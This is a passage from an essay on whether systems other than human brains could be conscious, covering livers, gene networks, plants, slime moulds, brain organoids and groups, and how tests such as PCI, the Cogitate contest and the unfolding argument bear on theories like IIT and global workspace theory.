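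Levin's other writings focus on evidence. *Generalizing frameworks for sentience beyond natural species* (Levin, 2022) rejects both verbal report and similarity to human brains as criteria for sentience. Rouleau and Levin want scientists to judge every system by the same behavioural standards. They point out that immunologists already talk about the memory of immune cells, and that few people object when a programmer says that software has learned something.

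A common standard makes sense for attributing learning, but it doesn't establish which systems have experience. Rouleau and Levin concede that a system could in principle produce the same functional results without feeling anything. Applying one standard to every system makes comparisons fairer, but we still need an argument that the evidence concerns experience.

### Whether a liver could be conscious

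Rouleau and Levin's most provocative example is the liver. In *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, Levin, writing online as mlevin77, answers the objection that nobody feels their liver being conscious by pointing out that you don't feel him being conscious either. This answers the objection, because one subject normally has no access to another's experience, but it gives no reason to think that livers are conscious.

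Levin says that our reasons for attributing consciousness to other people also apply to organs. In his talk, he lists shared cellular mechanisms, problem-solving, evolutionary relationships and certain causal structures. But shared cellular mechanisms and ancestry can't be enough for consciousness, because an anaesthetized brain still has its ion channels and its evolutionary history. The cerebellum also has more neurons than the rest of the brain, yet apparently contributes little to experience. Problem-solving and causal structure are better candidates, but theories of consciousness disagree about them.

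SelfAwarePatterns objects to the method of substitution itself, much as workspace theorists can object to the small-network argument, because researchers expect a short summary of a theory to be read with its background in neuroscience and biology. For instance, a local computer network might count as a basic global workspace, but it lacks a body that can sense and act, memory of past events, and imagination. On this view, Rouleau and Levin have shown that theorists state their theories loosely, but not whether livers are conscious.

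SelfAwarePatterns accepts as valid the reply that every piece of background theorists add to a theory also excludes some animals. A theory that covers all animal life, as many people want, will probably cover a good deal else. The objection is still right that replacing words in a theory can't show that a liver feels anything. But Rouleau and Levin are right that the background belongs in the theory, because an investigator can look for imagination in a liver, and fail to find it, only if the theory requires imagination.

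The gut is a useful comparison because it has neurons of its own. Hasler (2026), in *Gut consciousness*, puts their number at 400 to 600 million and points out that stretches of intestine still produce coordinated contractions after someone disconnects them from the brain and spinal cord. Whether the gut has a global workspace depends on what we mean by "broadcast":

| Requirement for broadcast | Liver | Gut | Four people in a meeting |
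|---|---|---|---|
| Signals from one part reach many others | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Signals compete, and the winner spreads to the whole system | No known evidence | Not shown | Roughly, if one person speaks at a time |
| The receivers can plan and report | No | No | Yes |

The loosest definition includes the gut, the liver and the meeting. Hasler judges that the gut has not been shown to meet the competition requirement, and he considers global workspace theory the weakest fit for the gut among the frameworks he applies. The strictest definition excludes the gut and the liver but not the meeting, so modelling a definition more closely on humans doesn't always limit it to systems that are more like a single brain.

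Hasler also distinguishes the claim that the gut contributes a great deal to a person's experience from the claim that it is a second, much simpler subject in the same body. He thinks most of the evidence supports the first claim, and he regards the second as a possibility that researchers could test. The same distinction applies to any organ. Levin's evidence therefore needs the same caution, because an organ that processes a lot of information might only be shaping the animal's experience.

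Levin's present view of the mind makes the inference from biology less direct. He thinks that minds are non-physical patterns that act through bodies, much as mathematical truths constrain physics. On his account, bodies and machines give these patterns a way into the physical world but don't produce them. He acknowledges that biologists and computer scientists find such dualism unfashionable, and says that he isn't a consciousness researcher. He also doubts that large minds are made of small ones, which avoids the combination problem, but he still has to find out which physical features allow a mind to act through a body or machine. His laboratory is studying that question, so nobody can yet use his metaphysics to determine whether a liver has those features.

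### Gene networks that learn

Panpsychists will learn little from experiments on cells, plants or groups until they answer the combination problem. Roelofs's rule implies that every system discussed below is a subject, however simple. On Hunt and Schooler's resonance theory, systems with synchronized parts are better candidates. Most other panpsychists have no rule for deciding which systems are subjects.

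Functionalists and supporters of IIT have more to examine. Some genes make proteins that switch other genes on or off, and a set of genes that control one another in this way is called a gene regulatory network. *Stochasticity, Bistability and the Wisdom of Crowds* explains how such a network might be trained the way Pavlov trained his dogs. Stress, such as heat or a toxic chemical, plays the part of the food, and the large change it causes in the cell's proteins plays the part of the salivation. Some other stimulus, which normally has little or no effect, plays the part of the bell.

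A very small network can learn such an association. Let S be the stress, W the weak stimulus, M a memory gene and R the gene that produces the response. Each is either on or off, and a dash marks its value at the next step:

M′ = M or (S and W)

R′ = S or (W and M)

M is off at first, so W alone doesn't switch on R. When S and W occur together, M switches on and then keeps itself on. After that, W is enough to produce the response without any stress. The network has learned the association without any change in its connections.

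This network can learn without being integrated in IIT's sense. M affects R, but R doesn't affect M, so a cut from R to M changes nothing and the pair's φₛ is 0. At most, M might be a tiny subject by itself, because it preserves its own state.

In *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*, Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025) trained computer models of gene networks by association. They found that training increased "causal emergence", which is roughly how much the state of the whole network reveals about its future beyond what the parts reveal separately. In his talk, Levin says that it rose gradually in some cases and in spurts in others. Causal emergence fell between stimulations, although the genes stayed active, and he compares this to the network falling asleep.

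That comparison goes well beyond the measurement. Suppose two switches change at random, except that if they match now, they will match at the next step, and if they differ now, they will differ then. Watching one switch doesn't help us predict its next state, which is equally likely to be on or off. If we watch both, we can predict whether they will match, which is 1 bit of information. The pair therefore carries information about its next state that neither switch carries alone, and a measure of causal emergence will detect it. But we have no reason to think that the pair is any more awake than two switches that change independently.

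IIT's published formulas don't apply to these two switches, because the formulas require that, given the system's present state, the chance of one unit switching on doesn't depend on whether another does. Causal emergence is therefore a different quantity from φₛ, and an increase in one doesn't show that the other has increased.

The increase in causal emergence may not track memory very closely. *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models* describes a method of erasing a simulated network's memories by giving it further stimuli, again without changing the connections. Erasing the memories did not reverse the gains in causal emergence from training. If causal emergence were a sign of experience, a network could apparently still show that sign after its memories had been erased.

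A functionalist could find something like a workspace in a bacterium. When *E. coli* is under stress, one master regulator changes the activity of many genes. This is broadcasting in a very loose sense, but it falls well short of a workspace in which contents compete for attention and the winner reaches systems for planning. The toy network also doesn't meet the conditions of higher-order theory, because M records that the stress and the weak stimulus occurred together but doesn't represent the network as being in any particular state.

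Pigozzi and colleagues studied models of gene networks, and according to IIT, a network simulated on a conventional computer would have no experience of its own. A living cell might, but to test this an investigator would have to intervene on its molecules and account for continuously varying concentrations, which IIT's present formulas don't cover.

*Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* gives a sensible outside assessment of the cellular research. It calls consciousness in cells the most speculative of three alternatives to standard theories and says the evidence is far from proving it. Levin and his colleagues don't claim otherwise. But the paper finds "because it does not involve a neuron" an unconvincing reason to dismiss the idea. A better reason is that the experiments measure learning and prediction, which can also occur without consciousness.

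### Plants and slime moulds

Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Paco Calvo have reviewed the evidence that plants might be sentient. In *Multiple ways to implement and infer sentience*, Rouleau and Levin think the two make a compelling case that plants anticipate events, assess risks, cooperate, mimic others and pursue goals. Rouleau and Levin also agree with them that scientists apply a double standard by treating such behaviour as evidence of a mind in animals but not in plants.

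One of the experiments on risk is a good test of that complaint. In 2016, Efrat Dener, Alex Kacelnik and Hagai Shemesh divided the roots of pea plants between two pots. Both pots supplied the same average amount of nutrients, but the supply was steady in one and variable in the other. The plants grew more roots in the steady pot when the average was high and in the variable pot when it was low. A hungry animal does something similar when it gambles on an uncertain source of food because the certain one is too small to keep it alive.

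But a plant could produce this pattern without comparing the pots. Suppose a root grows only when it has at least 3 units of nutrient. If both pots average 2 units, the root in the steady pot never grows, while the root in a pot that alternates between 0 and 4 grows half the time. If both average 4, the root in the steady pot always grows, while the root in a pot that alternates between 2 and 6 grows only half the time. The preference reverses even though each root follows the same fixed rule. Peas may well use a more complicated mechanism, but we can't infer that from this behaviour alone.

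The evidence for associative learning in plants is weaker. Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported in 2016 that pea seedlings learned to grow towards the airflow from a fan that had previously signalled where light would appear. In 2020, Kasey Markel repeated the experiment with more plants and found no evidence of learning.

Slime moulds provide a better example of simple learning. In 2016, Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour made *Physarum* cross a bridge to reach its food. The bridge contained quinine or caffeine, which the organism avoids, at doses that did it no harm. At first it crossed slowly and cautiously, but after several days it crossed as fast as slime moulds on a plain bridge. Its caution returned after two days without the substance. Slime moulds that had got used to quinine still avoided caffeine, so they hadn't just become tired or insensitive.

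This is habituation, a kind of learning that Ludwig considered as a possible marker of consciousness, but only in animals with visual systems like ours. The slime mould shows why a limit is needed. The experiment doesn't establish whether a single cell without neurons has experience or whether habituation can occur without experience.

Jon Mallatt and colleagues have argued against plant consciousness by looking at mechanisms instead of behaviour. *Phenomenal Consciousness and Emergence* argues for the general position that life is necessary for consciousness because it gives an organism an individual body, and therefore an individual perspective. Life isn't sufficient, because many organisms and organs are alive without being conscious, so consciousness also requires special features of complex nervous systems.

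The two sides could agree about every experiment on peas and still disagree about whether peas feel anything. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo think that we should draw the same conclusions from the same behaviour in plants and animals. Mallatt's side can reply that we trust an animal's behaviour partly because we know something about the nervous system behind it, so treating plants differently needn't be a double standard. The strength of this reply depends on how theorists define the special features. If they define them by what they do, such as building a detailed map of the surroundings, investigators can look for them in plants, but if they define them as neural, they rule plants out before doing any experiments.

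Functionalists can side with either camp, because they can define the causal role in terms of flexible behaviour or detailed maps. IIT gives no usable answer, because nobody can calculate whether φₛ is higher for the whole organism than for its cells or regions. Signals travel both up and down a plant, and neighbouring regions of a slime mould affect one another, so no missing connection makes φₛ automatically 0. Under IIT, a plant might therefore be one subject or billions of tiny ones.

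Under information closure theory, a change in a slime mould's surroundings can lower its consciousness score without changing the slime mould itself. After the slime mould habituates to quinine, its internal state carries information about its surroundings, and this counts towards consciousness as long as the bridge reliably contains quinine. If the experimenters began choosing the substance at random each day, the same internal state would carry no information about the bridge, and this contribution to the score would disappear.

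### Organoids and neurons in a dish

Neural organoids are small clusters of brain tissue grown from stem cells. They develop some of the layers and cell types of an early human brain and produce coordinated electrical activity. They present the opposite problem to a slime mould, because they have human neurons but no body and no way to report any experience.

In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues gave a flat culture of neurons a very simple body by connecting it to the video game *Pong*. They grew about 800,000 human or mouse cells on a chip covered in electrodes. Some electrodes stimulated the cells in a pattern that indicated the ball's position, and the activity of other cells moved the paddle. The cells received a predictable pulse when the paddle hit the ball and several seconds of random stimulation when it missed. The cultures' rallies became longer within about five minutes of play,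 but cultures that received no feedback didn't improve.

The paper's title, *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*, caused an argument. Fuat Balci and other scientists objected to its claims of intelligence and sentience in 2023, and Kagan's group published a reply about the meaning of the words. Seth points out that Kagan's group used "sentience" to mean sensitivity or responsiveness, without implying experience. The result supports the title in that sense. But people who use "sentience" to mean feeling have good reason to object, because responsiveness alone doesn't show feeling; a thermostat is responsive too.

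The cultures acted as if they were avoiding the random stimulation. Kagan's group explained this by proposing that neurons tend to change their activity in ways that make their input more predictable, which doesn't require the cultures to dislike the stimulation. The random stimulation also isn't a signal of damage, so it doesn't meet the narrow definition of pain given earlier. A looser definition, on which a state is unpleasant if a system changes its behaviour to get less of it, would attribute unpleasant states to the cultures, but also to a simple program that learns from penalties.

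The control cultures show how functionalism and IIT differ. A functionalist will usually be more impressed by the cultures that learned, because their activity guided behaviour and changed in response to the results. IIT's verdict depends on how the cells affect one another, which may be much the same in a culture whose activity doesn't move the paddle. Learning would matter only if it altered the cells' connections or present state. Under IIT, tissue that does nothing useful could therefore have about as much experience as tissue that plays *Pong*, and supporters have reason to consider whether an inactive organoid is conscious if its neurons form dense loops.

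In 2019, Cleber Trujillo and colleagues found that the electrical rhythms of cortical organoids changed over several months in some of the same ways as those of babies born prematurely. But researchers disagree about when experience begins in human infants, so a resemblance to a very premature baby is suggestive but hard to interpret. A panpsychist who accepts the resonance theory might give the rhythms more weight, because she could treat synchronized activity as evidence that the neurons form one subject.

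An organoid's lack of a body also matters more to some theorists than to others. Seth's biological naturalism does not exclude organoids, since their cells are alive, but they have no body to regulate, and Seth thinks emotion comes from regulating a body. A functionalist might appeal to Block's story of a brain that can still think and feel after losing its body. The story gives us little reason to think an organoid has experiences, though, because the brain in it has years of memories and an adult's abilities, while an organoid has never had a body.

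Someone who thinks that only neurons can support experience can't rule out brain organoids on that basis, because they contain neurons. She needn't think that having neurons is enough for experience, but she has to say what neurons must do to support it. She can then ask whether anything else does the same thing.

### Teams and online groups

Engel and Malone (2018), in *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, applied a measure from consciousness research to groups of people. They call it "phi" and describe it as capturing both the variety of a group's activity and how well the activity holds together. They had three main results:

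- Teams of four people with a higher measured phi did better on a wide range of tasks.
- Groups of Wikipedia editors with a higher measured phi wrote better articles.
- The measured phi of people and computers communicating on the internet rose over six years.

Engel and Malone conclude that phi could be a useful measure of how well people collaborate. Their findings are correlations, so the Wikipedia result could also arise if important topics attract both able editors and more discussion. None of the findings depends on whether a group has experience.

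The measured phi also differs from the Φ of IIT. Barrett and Seth (2011), in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, explain that researchers could rarely measure even an early version of Φ, because few biological systems have the idealized form it requires. They proposed two substitutes that work with ordinary recordings, and other researchers have proposed many more. Tegmark (2016), in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, classifies these measures partly by five ways of modelling a system as separate parts and twelve choices of which probabilities to compare. These two decisions alone allow sixty measures.

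Measures based on recordings can find integration where there is none. Suppose that Ana and Ben, who have no influence on each other, follow the same news feed, which reports a new coin toss every minute. Ana repeats each result at once, and Ben repeats it a minute later. In a recording of what they say, Ana's present word always predicts Ben's next one. Neither person's own words predict what that person will say next, so the pair has 1 bit of information that its members lack. An investigator who followed IIT's method would change what Ana says, see that Ben carries on as before, and conclude that the pair isn't integrated.

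A recording can also lead to the opposite mistake of missing integrated information that is present. The two units that copied each other in the earlier example had a φₛ of 2 ibits when both were on. If nobody disturbs them, they stay on forever, and a recording shows no change. Any measure of how much knowing their state at one moment reduces uncertainty about the next will be 0, because there is no uncertainty to reduce.

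A team whose members interact could have a positive φₛ, but IIT's exclusion rule would still probably prevent it from being a subject. The team can't be a complex if any member's brain has a higher φₛ than the team does. That is likely, because people in a meeting exchange only a few words a second, while each person's brain contains trillions of connections. For a group to become a subject, its members would have to be connected so closely that the group was more integrated than any of them, and then they would no longer be subjects themselves.

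*The integrated information theory of consciousness* (2021) argues that Φ measures how effectively a varied network spreads information throughout itself, and that it is a mistake to identify this with consciousness, as IIT does. This offers another explanation of why Φ might be useful for studying teams, since good teams presumably spread information effectively. Engel and Malone's results are therefore what we'd expect if the criticism is right. But they are also compatible with IIT, because the theory doesn't imply that every quantity resembling Φ tracks experience.

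Global workspace theorists have more trouble excluding a team. In a meeting, specialists work in parallel and compete for a limited channel, since only one person can usefully speak at a time. Everyone hears the speaker and can remember, report and plan around what was said. This arrangement fits the theory more closely than anything in a liver or a plant. A workspace theorist could say that members do too much of the thinking privately, or adopt a rule that one conscious subject cannot contain others, but both replies need a reason beyond the wish to exclude meetings. Schwitzgebel's argument about the United States raised the same difficulty on a larger scale.

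Panpsychists disagree about whether a group can be conscious. James denied that his group of twelve men had any collective awareness of their sentence. Roelofs would say that a group shares its members' experiences, though those experiences may have very little unity. A constitutive panpsychist already believes that one subject can consist of others, so she can't deny that a group is conscious merely because its members are. To deny it, she needs to explain why neurons combine into a person but people in a meeting don't combine into a larger subject.

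## Whether the criteria can be tested

Livers and pea plants can't report what they feel, so researchers test their theories of consciousness on people and then apply them to other systems. This practice is the evidential form of neurocentrism. Even in studies of rats, researchers look for signs that accompany experience in people.

### Extending a rule beyond humans

The reasoning that leads from people to other systems, the extension argument, has four steps:

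1. A rule correctly tells us when people are conscious, in every case where we can check it against their reports.
2. It succeeds because it describes what experience depends on in people.
3. Experience depends on the same thing in every system.
4. The rule therefore gives correct verdicts on systems that can't report.

Kanai and Fujisawa defend this kind of inference by comparing it with the study of exoplanets and the Earth's core.

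Researchers can measure many things about a slime mould, but they don't agree on any measurement that would come out differently if it felt nothing. In contrast, the Earth's core and planets around other stars have effects that our instruments can detect. Earthquake waves that pass through the core would arrive at different times and places if it were made of something else, and a planet slightly dims its star as it crosses in front. Kanai and Fujisawa accept that consciousness is a special case in this respect.

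Geologists can also squeeze iron in a laboratory to pressures like those in the core, so they can test their theories under the relevant conditions. Experiments on human brains cover a much narrower range of conditions. Under one possible rule, a system is conscious if it responds to a disturbance in a complex way. A second rule adds that the system must be alive, and a third adds that it must have a cortex. The people in these experiments are all alive and have a cortex, so the results fit the three rules equally well. Yet the rules disagree about an octopus and a computer if both respond in a complex way.

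Someone could reasonably prefer the first rule because it is the simplest, just as physicists prefer laws that don't mention particular places. But the human experiments favour neither that rule nor the rule about the cortex.

### A complexity index for human brains

The perturbational complexity index (PCI), which researchers developed from the ideas behind IIT, provides some of the best evidence that they can detect consciousness without asking for a report. In *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013) used a magnetic coil to send a pulse through the skull into the cortex, and recorded the response for 300 milliseconds with electrodes on the scalp. They estimated where in the cortex the signals came from, then filled in a table with a row for each place and a column for each moment, writing 1 where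 the pulse caused significant activity and 0 everywhere else. They compressed the table as a computer compresses a file, and the index is its compressed size, adjusted for the overall amount of activity.

A response that stays near the coil produces a table of mostly zeros, which compresses well. A response in which every area switches on and off together also compresses well, because the rows repeat. The index is high only when the pulse reaches many areas and they respond differently. In one sleeping volunteer, a stronger pulse turned a local response into a wave across the cortex, but the index rose only from 0.21 to 0.23, compared with 0.51 when the same person was awake.

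| Condition | Range of PCI |
|---|---|
| Awake (32 people) | 0.44–0.67 |
| Non-dreaming sleep or general anaesthesia (24 people) | 0.12–0.31 |
| Partial sedation with propofol (6 people) | 0.34–0.42 |
| Vegetative state (6 patients) | 0.19–0.31 |
| Locked-in syndrome (2 patients) | 0.51–0.62 |

Patients with locked-in syndrome are aware but almost completely paralysed, so the index doesn't just measure how much someone can do. One volunteer also scored 0.46 during the stage of sleep associated with vivid dreams, and reported a dream on waking. The review *Consciousness and complexity* finds that related measures follow the same pattern under ketamine, when people can't respond but may later describe experiences they had.

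Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, looked for a cut-off on the index between conscious and unconscious conditions, using 150 people who could say, at the time or later, whether they had been conscious. The cut-off sorted every case correctly, but they had chosen it to fit those cases, so its performance on other people is a better test. Among 38 minimally conscious patients, who show slight but definite signs of awareness, the index detected 94.7 per cent. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, used the same cut-off in a smaller group and detected 92 per cent.

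Casarotto and colleagues also found high values in 9 of 43 patients in a vegetative state, who showed no signs of awareness. The researchers suggest that these patients may have a capacity for consciousness that they can't express. The patients couldn't confirm this, so the conclusion relies on the extension argument. The argument is quite persuasive here because an injured human brain is still very similar to the brains on which the researchers tested the index.

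Other researchers have extended the method. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* reports that a version of the index falls sharply when rats are anaesthetized. *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures* (Colombi, Nieus and colleagues, 2021) studies the responses of neurons in a dish, and *‘Consciousnessoids’* discusses using the index on brain organoids. An experimenter can compare the same rat awake and anaesthetized, but has no independent way to tell when, if ever, a dish of neurons is conscious.

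The human cut-off doesn't apply to unfamiliar systems either. According to *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, the standard index requires at least 60 recording channels and a model of where in the brain the signals arise. A score of 0.4 from a chip full of electrodes, or from a slime mould that responds over minutes, has no agreed meaning. A low score also wouldn't show that a slime mould lacks experience.

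A high score can also mislead. *Beyond mimicry* proposes a version of the index for digital systems, in which an investigator flips bits and measures how complex the resulting changes are. But a good encryption program is designed so that changing one bit of a message changes about half the bits of the coded version, with no obvious pattern. The response is widespread and hard to compress, like that of an awake brain, but it gives us no reason to think that the program feels anything. Under the proposal, investigators would also check whether complexity grows with the demands of a task and predicts how well the system handles new cases. These checks might exclude the encryption program, but they would make the index more of a test of ability.

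Even in humans, the index doesn't establish which theory is right. The results fit what Barrett and colleagues call weak IIT, which is meant only to explain consciousness in particular experimental conditions. They arguably fit global workspace theory too. Only strong IIT, which identifies experience with the theory's quantities in every system, can be used to judge whether a grid of logic gates is conscious.

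### A contest between two theories

Researchers usually test one theory at a time, often their own. The Cogitate Consortium instead brought supporters of IIT and the neuronal version of global workspace theory together with researchers who favoured neither. They agreed in advance on three predictions and on what would count as failure, and the neutral researchers collected and analysed the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

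The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to watch for a few target images, but the researchers concentrated on the other images. Brain scanners measured blood flow in 120 participants and magnetic fields in 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains.

| Prediction about | IIT | Global workspace theory | Result |
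|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain represents what someone sees | Mainly at the back of the cortex | Also in the prefrontal cortex | Both areas distinguished faces from objects; the back was much better at distinguishing which way a face pointed |
| How long the activity lasts | As long as the image | A burst when the image appears and another when it goes | Some activity at the back lasted; the prefrontal cortex showed no burst at the end |
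| Which areas synchronize | Areas at the back, throughout the experience | The prefrontal cortex and visual areas, briefly | The planned measure supported neither theory |

The main problem for global workspace theory was the lack of a second burst of activity when the image disappeared. A person's experience clearly changes when a face is replaced by a blank screen, so the workspace should update. In this analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern, although 10 electrodes elsewhere did. IIT did better on duration, since 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex stayed active for as long as the image was visible. But information about which way a face pointed faded after half a second, while the participant could still see the face.

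IIT's main failure was that the lasting synchronization it predicted did not appear. Its supporters can point out that only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. A further, unplanned measure found brief links of the kind that global workspace theorists had predicted. It also found links among visual areas, but these were also brief.

We can learn very little from these results about a system without a cortex. Ferrante and colleagues say that the mathematical or computational core of each theory is hard to test directly, so they tested claims about where in the brain that core operates. A workspace theorist could give up the claim about the prefrontal cortex and still look for a workspace in an octopus or a computer. If IIT had passed every test, we would have learned more about the back of the human cortex, but not whether a grid of logic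 gates is conscious. The participants also saw all the images clearly, so the experiment compared one experience with another. That helps to test what an experience depends on, but not what separates a conscious system from an unconscious one.

Theories also share predictions. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige argue in *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) that a contest like this counts against a class of predictions, not a single theory. Some higher-order theorists also expect to find the content of experience in the prefrontal cortex, and recurrent processing theorists expect to find it at the back of the brain.

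*Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025) reports a debate in which supporters of leading theories said what evidence would challenge their theories. Stanislas Dehaene said that global workspace theory would be challenged if people could experience two incompatible things at the same moment. Testing this would presumably require asking people what they experienced. Mudrik and colleagues note that all the theories they discuss deal mainly with the cortex, and that the theorists still disagree about how to identify conscious states. They also cite a study in which an experiment's methods predicted which theory it would support, regardless of its results.

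### Two networks with the same outputs

In 2019, Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger, Kathryn Hess and Michael Herzog argued in *The unfolding argument* that IIT faces a deeper problem, which better experiments could not fix. Suppose we want a lamp to light when someone presses a button and then stay lit. Two units, A and B, can do this by keeping each other on. At each step, each unit is on if someone is pressing the button or if the other unit was on one step earlier. The lamp is lit when A is on.

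We can also build a chain in which signals only move forward. C copies the button, D copies C's previous state and E copies D's. This lamp is lit when any of the three units is on. Here is what happens if someone presses the button only at the first step:

| Step | A and B | C, D and E | Lamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on, on | on, off, off | Both lit |
| 2 | on, on | off, on, off | Both lit |
| 3 | on, on | off, off, on | Both lit |
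| 4 | on, on | off, off, off | Only the first lamp lit |

The lamps match for three steps, no matter how the button is used. Keeping them matched for each further step requires one more unit in the chain. Under IIT's 2023 definitions, A and B form a tiny conscious subject once they are on, while the chain, which has no feedback, has no experience.

Doerig and colleagues apply this to people. Any experiment lasts a limited time, so an enormous feedforward network could in principle do everything a person does in it, including saying that she sees red. Their argument has four premises:

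1. Scientists test theories of consciousness against reports and other behaviour.
2. For any network with feedback, there could be a feedforward network with the same behaviour.
3. No test of behaviour can tell the two apart.
4. Scientists can't settle the matter by looking inside, because they are trying to find out which inner workings go with experience.

If supporters of IIT accept the feedforward network's reports as evidence, their theory is false, because it implies that the network has no experience. If they dismiss the reports, they are using their theory to decide which reports to believe, and it is hard to see how any report could count against the theory.

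Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues objected in 2020 that this reasoning is behaviourist. Reports aren't the only evidence, since we each know from our own experience that we are conscious, and we can study how systems work as well as what they do. A brain measure can also become evidence in its own right once researchers have validated it. Casarotto and colleagues, for example, treat a high PCI as evidence of consciousness in patients who show no behavioural signs of it. But those patients make no reports for the index to contradict, whereas IIT's supporters would have to use their theory to overrule a system that says it is conscious.

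Niccolò Negro replied that IIT begins with the features of experience, so its support comes partly from how well it explains them. This gives its supporters a reason to dismiss the feedforward network's reports. The strength of that reason depends on the axioms and the step from them to physical requirements, both of which critics dispute.

The problem doesn't depend on anyone building such a network, because a similar one could arise inside a single brain. Melanie Boly, who spoke for IIT in the debate that Mudrik and colleagues describe, says that consciousness depends on whether neurons are ready to affect one another, not on whether they are active. Suppose a surgeon briefly disables some of a woman's neurons that would have stayed silent anyway. Her other neurons all do what they would have done, so she says the same things. Under IIT, her experience may still have changed, but nobody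 could tell from her reports.

Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel generalized the argument in *Falsification and consciousness* (2021). To test a theory, we compare the experience it predicts from a system's inner workings with the experience we infer from the system's reports. If the inner workings can vary while the reports stay the same, we can swap one system for another and change the prediction without changing the inference. The theory must then be wrong about at least one of the two systems. If the prediction can never differ from the inference, no test can show that the theory is wrong.

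The lamps illustrate both possibilities. Suppose a lit lamp counts as a report of experience. A theory that requires feedback is then right about A and B but wrong about the chain. A theory that counts anything with a lit lamp as conscious is right about all three, but only because it treats the evidence for experience as experience itself.

Functionalists face the same choice. If a functionalist cares only about inputs and outputs, she treats the two networks as equivalent when their inputs and outputs match, so the unfolding argument doesn't affect her. But her theory is then like the second theory about the lamps, and no report could count against it. Most functionalists also care about what happens in between. A global workspace theorist looks for competition and broadcasting, and a feedforward network might produce a person's reports without either. The theorist must then accept the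 reports and conclude that a workspace isn't necessary for consciousness, or dismiss the reports, as IIT's supporters do.

Researchers can avoid the dilemma in practice by testing theories only where they have good reason to trust reports, as with healthy, awake adults. This may be enough to choose between theories of human consciousness, but it does not test whether those theories apply to other systems.

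### The dispute over whether IIT is scientific

The Cogitate researchers announced their first results in 2023, and some news coverage presented IIT as a leading theory that had done well. That September, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They complained that the experiments had tested claims about brain areas, many of which other theories share, and not the theory as a whole. They also worried about the ethical consequences if the public came to believe what IIT implies about, for example, organoids and coma patients.

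Many other researchers objected to calling IIT pseudoscience. David Chalmers, who thinks the theory has serious problems, called the charge disproportionate. The critics restated their case in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, arguing that IIT is unscientific because nobody could test its core claims even in principle. Tononi and colleagues replied in the same journal that IIT starts from experience and explains it in testable terms. They saw the attack as a sign of crisis among computational functionalists, whose approach IIT challenges. In another response, Alex Gomez-Marin and Anil Seth urged the field to move beyond accusations of pseudoscience.

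The critics are right that the Cogitate experiment didn't test IIT's central identity claim, and Ferrante and colleagues say much the same. But "pseudoscience" usually suggests that a theory's supporters protect it from evidence. IIT's supporters publicly agreed on what would count as failure, and one important prediction failed. Whether they now revise their views is a fairer test of their attitude to evidence than whether they can measure Φ.

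The charge of untestability applies much better to strong IIT than to weak IIT. It also applies to some of IIT's rivals. A workspace theorist who says that a machine with a workspace would be conscious can't check this any more than Tononi can check whether a grid of logic gates is conscious. She could avoid the charge by limiting her theory to humans, but then it wouldn't help identify nonhuman minds.

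### What could count against panpsychism

No known experiment could show that an electron has experience, or that it doesn't. Panpsychists hold that experience is what mass and charge are in themselves, so a conscious electron would behave exactly as physicists already expect. Panpsychism could still lose support through argument. For example, the argument from emergence would fail if someone showed how experience follows from ordinary physical facts, and a proof that subjects can't combine would refute constitutive panpsychism.

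Panpsychists who add a rule for picking out subjects make claims that are easier to test. In *Toward a true understanding of consciousness*, Keppler (2026) argues that experience is basic but accepts that a theory still needs a criterion for when a physical system has a definite conscious state, and that this criterion must fit the data. He proposes that a brain has such a state when it resonates with the zero-point field, the background of electromagnetic fluctuations present even in empty space. He admits that this mechanism still needs experimental support. If researchers found no such resonance in conscious brains, his rule would fail, but experience could still be basic.

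Synchrony is central to Hunt and Schooler's resonance theory, but Boly mentions that during some epileptic seizures, neurons fire as much as they can and in close synchrony, and the person loses consciousness. Synchrony alone therefore can't be enough to make a person a single subject. Hunt and Schooler can answer that neurons in a seizure exchange little information. If their rule also requires information exchange, it resembles the idea behind PCI, and much of the same human evidence supports it.

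But this kind of evidence can only be about the person. When she loses consciousness, a panpsychist can say that her neurons or particles still have experiences. Roelofs can go further and say that she is still a subject, but one whose experience has lost its unity. Neither claim predicts anything she could tell us when she wakes up.

Keppler also thinks panpsychists can reinterpret the leading neuroscientific theories in their own terms. If so, evidence for one of those theories is not a reason to prefer panpsychism to physicalism.

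### Widening the tests step by step

Kanai and Fujisawa want to develop a theory in humans and then apply it everywhere. Jonathan Birch calls this kind of approach "theory-heavy". In *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (2022), he recommends a "theory-light" approach, which starts from a modest hypothesis that supporters of many theories could accept. The hypothesis is that consciously perceiving something helps a creature do a cluster of things that it does worse, or not at all, when it perceives the same thing unconsciously.

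The abilities that may be linked to conscious perception include trace conditioning, in which an animal learns that a tone predicts a puff of air despite a short silence between them. They also include quickly reversing what one has learned when the rewards change, and learning connections between different senses. To test the hypothesis in bees, an investigator would first find out whether they have these abilities. She would then try to hide a signal from the bees' awareness by masking it with a second signal, as experimenters do with people by flashing one image just after another. If masking removed all these abilities together while the bees still responded to the signal in simpler ways, that would suggest that a single process underlies them, as conscious perception may in humans.

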